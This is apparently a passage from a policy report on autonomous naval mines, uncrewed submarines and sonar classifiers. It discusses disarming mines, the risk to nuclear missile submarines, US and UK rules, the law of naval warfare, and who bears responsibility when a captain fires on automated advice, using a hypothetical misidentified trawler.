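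Publicly reported trials have mainly tested navigation, endurance, sensors and remote operation. In 2025, operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was in British waters, which shows that a long-distance link can work, but not that it can work when the vessel has to stay hidden. None of the four countries seems to have reported a trial in which one of these vessels chose and attacked a target without a person's approval.

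### Permission to attack within set limits

Supporters of these weapons argue that a commander can approve an attack in advance by setting the area, the dates and the type of target. A wire-guided torpedo already works on this principle for a few minutes after its wire breaks. Supporters do not usually propose letting a submarine roam the ocean looking for enemies.

Much of the case for letting these weapons attack without an operator rests on the difficulty of communication. If a weapon may attack only after it has received approval, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, and in many places no link exists. These weapons also spare crews from waiting for weeks in a dangerous strait. The National Research Council also listed as advantages endurance, low cost and the chance to block a passage without sinking anyone, because an enemy who knows about a minefield may stay away.

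Almost every large submerged vessel in the open ocean belongs to a navy, whereas a weapon on land has to distinguish soldiers from civilians and one at the surface has to distinguish warships from merchant ships. Classifying the target as a submarine therefore removes most of the risk to civilians, provided that the classifier works and the torpedo stays away from the surface.

Opponents can answer that advance approval is less informed the longer the weapon waits. An officer who fires a wire-guided torpedo knows what the situation was a few minutes ago, while one who lays a mine for 60 days has to guess which ships and submarines will pass, who will own them and whether the war will still be going on. A short time limit makes the guess safer, but it removes some of the endurance that made the mine attractive.

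It is easier to restrict attacks to a fixed area with a moored mine than with an uncrewed submarine, because the submarine's estimate of its position drifts while it is submerged. If the drift were 0.5% of the distance travelled, for example, the estimate would be wrong by 5 km after 1,000 km without a position fix. A moored mine can launch a torpedo that runs for 7 km, so the boundary also has to allow for that distance.

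### Calling the weapon off

A captain can recall a crewed submarine, although the order may take hours to arrive. The CAPTOR mine had an arming delay, but public accounts describe no way to switch the mine off. If the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire, the mines might have kept attacking.

The National Academies published an earlier panel's view that existing technology could switch whole minefields on and off by remote command. Budget documents indicate that a newer American mine, the CDM, has an acoustic link for remote control, according to Marine Technology News. Remote control also gives a state more legal freedom to lay mines in peacetime. According to the National Research Council's summary of the peacetime rules, a state may place controlled mines in international waters without notice if they do not interfere unreasonably with other uses of the sea, but it may lay armed mines there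 before a conflict only in special circumstances. The 1907 Hague convention on mines sets separate limits.

An off switch has to work on every mine. If each command has an independent 90% chance of reaching each mine in a field of 100, an average of ten mines remain armed after one attempt and 0.1 after three. But a mine with a broken receiver would stay armed after all three. Mine hunters would then have to find it, at their usual detection rates, and it would be floating well above the seabed.

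A mine would be safer if, instead of waiting for an order to disarm, it stayed armed only while it kept receiving an encrypted "remain armed" message. Suppose the navy sends one message each day, each has a 90% chance of arriving, and the mine disarms after three consecutive misses. If the navy stopped sending messages at a ceasefire, the mine would disarm within about three days, even if its receiver had failed. However, about 5% of the mines would disarm by accident during a 60-day deployment, and an enemy who jammed the messages could disarm the rest. Whether a navy accepts these risks depends on whether it is more afraid of a minefield that no longer blocks the enemy or of a mine sinking a ship after the war has ended.

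### Neutral and friendly submarines

A signature library identifies a submarine's design more easily than its nationality. More than a dozen navies have operated the German Type 209 family, which included the San Luis, and Russia, China, India, Iran and Vietnam have all used the Kilo class. A mine meant for one navy's Kilos could easily attack another's. Submarines of the same design sound slightly different, but Tyagi's experiment with ordinary ships showed that identifying individual vessels by their noise is unreliable.

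Friendly submarines are easier to protect because their owner can record the sound they make, but the recording has to match the sound that reaches the mine. A damaged propeller, an unusual speed or a new pump could change that sound, and the mine would then classify a friendly submarine as unknown. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake when they took a missing friendly reply as evidence of an enemy. A submarine could carry a transponder that answers an acoustic challenge, but both the challenge and the answer would reveal where it is.

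The standard remedy is to keep one's own submarines out of the area. Navies already assign their submarines separate waters to prevent collisions and accidental attacks. This works among allies who share their plans, but it does little to protect neutral submarines, which are also hiding and whose governments will not disclose their locations. The US could announce the minefield, as states are expected to do for armed mines, and leave neutrals to avoid it. A warning shifts some of the responsibility, as the National Research Council pointed out, but it also lets the enemy avoid the minefield.

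The Council reported a related complaint from US officers that mines in general restrict their own fleet as much as the enemy's. A remote switch would help by turning the mines off while a friendly submarine passes.

### If the target carries nuclear weapons

Several states keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. Britain and France each try to keep at least one of these submarines at sea at all times. Sinking one submarine could destroy every missile a country had on patrol, and its government might conclude that someone was trying to disarm it before a nuclear strike.

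If a mine sank a missile submarine, the cause might stay unclear for days. Missile submarines avoid transmitting, so headquarters may know only that the submarine has failed to return. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in peacetime in 2000, after a torpedo exploded aboard, Russian officials suggested for months that a foreign submarine had collided with it. In a war, the country that lost the submarine would have good reason to suspect an attack, and the side that laid the mine might not know that the mine had fired.

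CAPTOR would have carried this risk. The National Research Council says the United States built a large stock of the mines to counter Soviet nuclear submarines, mainly in allied and international waters. Planners considered laying a barrier of them between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and some older Soviet missile submarines passed through those waters to patrol off the American coast. Public accounts don't cover whether the mine's signature library treated missile submarines differently from attack submarines.

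Engineers could program the classifier to spare missile submarines. If 100 enemy submarines crossed a barrier, five of them carrying nuclear missiles, and the software recognised and spared 90% of those five, an average of 0.5 missile submarines would still be open to attack. Raising the recognition rate to 99% would require recordings that few navies have. The classifier would also spare attack submarines with similar machinery.

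Defenders of these weapons reply that crewed submarines create the same danger. In the 1980s, the US Navy openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines early in a conventional war, so a sinking might have resulted from policy rather than error. This is a fair objection to blaming autonomy alone, but a government can cancel such a policy and send its captains new orders. Even a captain who has not received them can hold fire because the contact sounds like a missile submarine, whereas a mine that cannot receive orders will apply the rule it had when the crew laid it.

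Keeping the weapons away from missile submarines is the more dependable protection. Mines near an enemy's attack submarine base, or across a strait that missile submarines do not use, would carry much less risk than mines laid across a missile submarine's patrol route. A navy can only keep them apart if it knows roughly where the missile submarines go, and their owners work hard to hide this.

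## Who answers for a decision made with automated advice

Two doctrines with similar names govern who answers when a ship fires on the wrong target. Command accountability is the naval rule that a captain answers for everything the ship does. Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A captain who trusted a faulty classifier would probably be held to account under the naval rule but not be liable under command responsibility.

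### The captain's duty in Navy Regulations

Article 0802 of the U.S. Navy's regulations, in the chapter *The Commanding Officer*, begins, "The responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute". The only exceptions are when a competent authority has relieved the captain or another regulation provides otherwise. The captain may delegate details to subordinates but stays responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command.

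Under the same article, a captain who departs from orders does so on his or her own responsibility and must report it immediately. The article also stresses the captain's duty to defend the command, which limits how far anyone can bind a captain in advance.

*The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) traces the rule to captains who sailed with written orders and had nobody to consult at sea. Pyle, a US Navy lawyer, considers the Navy's version the most absolute in the American armed forces. The Navy often enforces it by removing a captain for "loss of confidence", which requires no trial or proof of a crime.

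The rule's wording already covers software. A captain who answers for a sonar operator's mistakes also answers for the classifier's, whether or not the captain understood the classifier or had any say in buying it.

### Liability for other people's crimes

The modern criminal doctrine of command responsibility owes much to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general in charge of the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His forces killed an estimated 35,000 civilians. An American military commission convicted him, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand because he had a duty to do what was in his power to protect civilians and prisoners. In a post-war trial of German commanders at Nuremberg, the judges required "a personal dereliction" by the accused. Courts still differ on how much a commander must have known.

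Pyle describes three standards courts could apply to a commander who uses an autonomous machine. Under strict liability, the commander would answer even for acts nobody could have predicted. A less severe standard would require the commander to understand the machine and take steps to stop it from committing a crime. The third would require the commander to monitor it and intervene. She thinks courts are unlikely to extend the doctrine of command responsibility to machines soon, because countries do not agree on a standard even for human subordinates.

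Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a classifier can't commit one. If the captain orders the shot, a court would judge the captain's own act, and an honest and reasonable mistake about the target is not normally a war crime.

### How the Navy dealt with the Fitzgerald

On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal while crossing shipping lanes near Japan. Seven American sailors died. The captain had gone to bed and left two junior officers in charge of navigation.

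The collision rules required the Fitzgerald to keep clear of three approaching vessels. According to Pyle, the two officers decided not to change course for the Crystal, partly because they had misidentified it, and they saw the danger only about a minute before the impact. The officer of the deck, who was in charge on the bridge, did not sound the danger signal or call the Crystal by radio. Navy procedures also required that officer to call the captain, who could then have taken over.

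The equipment was in poor condition too. ProPublica reported in 2019 that one of the ship's radars could not track nearby vessels automatically, and that a sailor had to press a button about a thousand times an hour to refresh its screen. Working radar might have given the team a better picture of the traffic, though it would not have made the officer of the deck call the captain.

The Navy removed the captain from command and brought criminal charges against him, including negligent homicide. It later dropped the homicide charge, and in 2019 it dismissed the rest for reasons that Pyle describes as unrelated to their substance. The officer of the deck pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also removed commanders at three levels above the ship. Pyle says the crew and the staffs above them had been carrying out orders, often over the protests of the leaders who later took the blame.

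The Navy therefore acted quickly, and it held others to account as well as the captain. His subordinates had broken the rules while he was asleep, but the Navy still held him responsible, partly because he had failed to create a culture in which they would have called him. The broken radar did not excuse him either, because a captain also answers for the state of the ship. The criminal case was much less decisive, and no court ever ruled on how much of the disaster was his fault.

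### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on weapons that act by themselves is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to an explanation quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023.

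Under its definitions, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of vessel, so an uncrewed submarine ordered to attack any Kilo-class submarine it found would be autonomous, even though an officer had chosen the type.

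The next table applies these definitions to systems like those in earlier sections. Its classifications are inferred from the text because the Pentagon rarely explains how it applies the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

| System | Probable status | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar classifier that is not part of a weapon system | Not covered | No |
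| Homing torpedo fired at a submarine the captain selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Automatic gun defending a crewed ship against missiles, with a sailor able to stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Uncrewed submarine that selects and attacks other submarines | Autonomous | Yes |
| CAPTOR or Hammerhead | Excluded as a mine | No |

The directive excludes mines without giving a reason. The exclusion is odd for CAPTOR and Hammerhead, because a mine that classifies a submarine and launches a torpedo at it meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it arguably covers the torpedo inside the mine. The Pentagon does not seem to have settled the point publicly. Other rules still require lawyers to review a new mine.

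A sonar classifier that only labels sounds is not a weapon system, but it may become part of a semi-autonomous weapon if engineers build it into a system that aims torpedoes. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies possible targets or points them out to an operator.

### Testing and senior review

Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off.

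Autonomous weapons that are not exempt also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research under secretary joins them for the first, and the acquisition under secretary for the second. In the second review, the officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment and in the data the weapon receives. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in an urgent case.

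The directive also requires testing of changes made after the initial operational test, to make sure that safety features still work. If the Navy connected a classifier such as SensorMAX to a weapon, testing each new version could take much longer than retraining it. That delay could conflict with the directive's requirement for proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in an unintended way.

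### The order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11. The update was partly meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon must also review the directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

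In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The concern is reasonable, since the 2023 text is most specific about testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues more modestly that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

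The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without releasing it. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

Congress has been considering its own rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would bind the Pentagon only if it became law.

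### Britain's wider rule

The UK Ministry of Defence published its own directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It implements principles from the ministry's 2022 policy, one of which is that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established, with a defined means of human control throughout each system's life.

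JSP 936 covers military AI in general, not only weapons, so a British sonar classifier falls under it even if it only advises. The main parts of the ministry must each appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upward. This makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk before a system went to sea.

American policy on AI that only advises is looser. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles in 2020, and a 2021 memo added six tenets on oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of military AI projects for the congressional watchdog GAO, said the memo is "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

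But naming a responsible officer does not guarantee a good decision. JSP 936 doesn't set a minimum hit rate or a maximum false alarm rate for a submarine classifier, and its requirement for human control is nearly as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The public also can't check how well British projects comply, because Britain has no equivalent of the GAO's survey of individual projects.

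### What the law asks before an attack at sea

The San Remo Manual, which a group of experts completed in 1994, is the most widely used summary of the law of naval warfare. Much of it reflects rules that states accept as binding, though it is not a treaty. In an armed conflict, an enemy submarine is a lawful target even when it is not attacking anyone. A neutral submarine normally isn't, and neither is a fishing boat that takes no part in the fighting.

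Under the manual, whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must do the following:

- gather the information that is feasible to get about whether anything other than a military target is in the area;
- do everything feasible, in the light of that information, to limit the attack to military targets;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or reduce accidental harm;
- hold fire if the expected accidental harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and call the attack off if this becomes clear later.

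"Feasible" depends on the situation. A captain with an hour can turn the ship and calculate a contact's range, but one with two minutes may only be able to question the sonar team. The law does not set a percentage of certainty that permits an attack, so a navy can't satisfy it by programming a 90% threshold. The duties also fall on planners, so they cover decisions made in the months before a patrol.

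### The 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes

The Hague convention of 1907 on submarine mines dates from just after the Russo-Japanese War, when drifting mines had killed many civilians. It set these limits:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.
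- A state may not mine an enemy's coast and ports with the sole aim of stopping commercial ships.

States that use anchored mines must also take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. They must do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. After the war, they must do what they can to remove their mines.

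The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, because acoustic mines did not exist when it was written. The San Remo Manual extends similar rules to modern mines. The ban on torpedoes that remain dangerous after a miss would apply to the torpedo inside a CAPTOR mine as much as to one fired by a ship.

The convention does not require a mine to distinguish a warship from a ferry, since no mine of the time could. Under the San Remo Manual, by contrast, a state that lays armed mines must announce them unless they can detonate only against military targets. A navy might claim this exception for Hammerhead, but the claim would be hard to justify if the classifier had even a small error rate, particularly as a neutral submarine can sound the same as an enemy one.

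### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one member state can block a decision.

Their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, which draws on reports by Reuters, the Guardian and others, describes the result as a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The chair had proposed two years of negotiation on a binding agreement, but some states rejected the word "negotiate", so the instrument may create no legal duties.

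Supporters of a treaty got the timetable they wanted but not the commitment. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States had proposed five more years of work toward a non-binding text, and Russia's procedural objections had led to some sessions being cancelled.

Even a binding agreement might leave out much of what navies do. The convention's existing protocol on mines excludes anti-ship mines at sea, and a new agreement could do the same. It probably also wouldn't cover sonar software that only advises, because a captain still decides whether to fire.

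### A wrong report with two minutes to decide

In a hypothetical case, a submarine is on wartime patrol when its classifier labels a new contact 5 km away as an enemy submarine, with 90% confidence. The captain thinks an enemy that close could fire within two minutes, and orders a torpedo launch. The contact is really a trawler, and the torpedo kills its crew of 12.

A captain who doesn't know how the engineers tested the classifier can't correct its 90% score for the conditions of the patrol. Suppose the classifier was well calibrated in testing, but half of the test recordings were of submarines. A score of 90% then means that a submarine is nine times as likely as another source to produce the sound. If only one contact in 100 on this patrol is an enemy submarine, the chance that this one is comes to about 8%. If intelligence has raised the starting estimate to one in ten, the chance is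 50%, but the screen still shows 90%.

Two minutes is enough for some checks. An experienced sonar supervisor could listen to the raw sound in less than a minute. If supervisors recognise 80% of submarines and mistake 10% of other contacts for one, and their errors are independent of the classifier's, a supervisor's agreement would raise the probability that the contact is a submarine from 8% to about 42%, and disagreement would lower it to about 2%. The echo from an active sonar pulse would return in under seven seconds, but the pulse would give away the position of the submarine that sent it and might not identify the contact.

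The captain also has choices besides firing and waiting, such as turning away and releasing a decoy. If the torpedo has a guidance wire, the decision can still be reversed after launch. At 40 knots the torpedo takes about four minutes to cover 5 km, so the crew has twice as long to recognise the mistake after firing as before. If they recognise it, the law requires the captain to call off the attack.

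### The duties of everyone involved

The captain had two minutes to decide, after years of decisions by other people. The table lists each person's duties, drawn from the rules above and ordinary good practice, and gives an example of a failure that would make that person answerable for the trawler.

| Person | Duty | Failure in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Report what the training data contained and which mistakes are known | Knew that some trawlers scored as submarines and did not report it |
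| Certifier | Test in realistic waters, state the limits, monitor the system in service | Approved the classifier for fishing grounds without testing it there |
| Operator | Compare the label with the sound and voice any doubt | Heard a trawler's engine and kept quiet |
| Captain | Know the limits, use the time available to check, decide | Fired without asking the sonar supervisor |
| Higher command | Decide where crews may use the classifier, set the rules of engagement, pass on known faults | Knew that another submarine had reported the same error and did not warn this one |

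Several people could be at fault at once, and one person's fault would not excuse another's. It is also possible that no one is at fault, because every classifier makes some mistakes, and careful people can approve and use one that is wrong in a critical case.

The evidence on the first two rows is not reassuring. The GAO's October 2026 report covered ten military AI projects, relying on one official for each. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in service, according to KJZZ, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets on responsible AI. Some projects were still at an early stage, so these answers may improve. The office that manages education on the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts.

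The Pentagon holds developers accountable more clearly for code than for what a neural network learns. Rules in effect since 8 September 2026 keep developers fully accountable for code written with AI tools and require people to review any AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But a classifier with flawless code can still mistake a trawler for a submarine because of the recordings it was trained on.

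Victims have little chance of successfully suing a manufacturer in the United States. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the dead sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars suits over combat activities. In 1996, the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. A state can compensate victims this way even if no individual was to blame.

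### The case for keeping naval accountability as it is

Pyle argues that the Navy can already respond to failures involving automated advice by prosecuting people, removing them from command or changing its policies, depending on the fault. Her main argument is that the Navy holds captains responsible for junior officers who get tired, misjudge situations and disobey orders, so it would be strange to excuse them for a machine that does what its programmers intended. Holding captains responsible also gives them a reason not to use a machine whose behaviour they can't foresee.

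In the trawler case, her approach immediately holds the captain, who ordered the shot, answerable for it. The inquiry can then trace fault up the chain of command, as it did after the Fitzgerald. Pyle would also accept that a captain may bear less of the blame if higher command imposed the classifier against the captain's advice.

Pyle's argument is weakest where she assumes that machines are predictable. A classifier returns the same answer whenever it is given the same recording, but nobody can list in advance which trawlers it will misclassify as submarines. She also quotes an objection from the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, that command governs relationships between people and a machine has no place in a chain of authority and obedience. A submarine captain can train a junior officer, question him and learn when to trust him, but can do little of this with a sealed classifier.

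The rule is a good way to ensure that somebody answers for a mistake, but removing the captain leaves the same classifier on every other submarine in the fleet. The Navy needs a separate investigation to prevent the next mistake.

### Sparrow's gap in responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He found nobody who could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers can't control what the machine does after it has learned from experience, and they may have warned the users about its limits. The commander did not choose the target. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

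Sparrow's argument is strong for a mine that selects a target weeks after its crew has left. He was not writing about software that only gives advice, and his argument is weaker in the trawler case because a person chose to fire and could have declined.

Some of his worry still applies. Suppose twelve people died even though the developer disclosed every known error, the certifier tested in similar waters, the operator heard nothing odd and the captain made every check there was time for. In that case nobody did anything wrong. The Navy could remove the captain, but that would look more like following custom than judging the captain guilty.

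Defenders of current practice can reply that blameless mistakes happened in war long before computers, and that the right response is to investigate them and compensate the victims. That argument is convincing when such mistakes are rare. It is less convincing if a navy installs software that it knows will cause some of them, because someone decided to accept that error rate and can answer for that decision.

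### Operators who take the blame for the system

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even with little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

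An inquiry into the trawler could easily follow this pattern. It would correctly find that the captain had the authority to hold fire and did not use it. But the captain could not inspect the network, did not know the mix of recordings behind the 90%, and had two minutes to decide. The sonar operator would be even more exposed to blame, since investigators could replay the sound, knowing it was a trawler, and ask why the operator did not hear one. In its published summary of the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy likewise blamed training and teamwork and left out the faulty identification equipment.

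Elish described a tendency rather than a rule for dividing responsibility, and she did not claim that operators are always innocent. A captain also has much more power than the typical operator in her examples. A captain who had months to prepare and never asked how the classifier performed in fishing grounds deserves some of the blame.

Her argument suggests that the inquiry should ask whether a competent person in the same seat, with the same screen and the same amount of time, would probably have done better. If not, the main fault lies with whoever designed, approved or imposed the arrangement. To judge this, investigators would need the original sound, the version of the classifier, and an exact record of what the screen showed and when. The data tapes from the Vincennes allowed much of that kind of comparison.

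### Binding instructions given in advance

If two minutes is too short for a responsible decision, commanders could make part of it earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. She intends them for autonomous systems that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in numbers too large to supervise.

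Devitt proposes that commanders first work with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. Planners would slow down fast events so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a surveillance mission lasting weeks. The commanders would then set out what the system may do, under which conditions, and who is accountable. Devitt leaves the actual limits to the people who write each directive.

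The same idea applies to a captain who receives automated advice. Suppose planners had replayed recordings from fishing grounds and found that a score of 90% was weak evidence there. They could have ordered captains in those waters never to fire on the classifier's report alone, and to turn away and release a decoy unless the supervisor also heard a submarine. The captain could spend the two minutes on the check set by the order instead of wondering what 90% meant. If the supervisor confirmed the report and it was still wrong, much of the responsibility would rest with the people who wrote and approved the order.

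This seems the best of the four ideas for preventing the accident, but it depends on how well the planners foresaw the situation. If the rule were based on a wrong error rate, every submarine crew that followed it would repeat the mistake. An enemy who learned the rule could hide among fishing boats. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because patients accept risks for themselves, while commanders accept them for their crews and for strangers.

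Such an instruction also could not fully bind an American captain. Under article 0802, a captain has a duty to defend the command and may depart from orders on his or her own responsibility. A captain who believed that the contact was about to fire could therefore ignore the instruction and shoot. If the contact turned out to be a trawler, the captain would have to explain the decision, but there would be a written standard for judging it.
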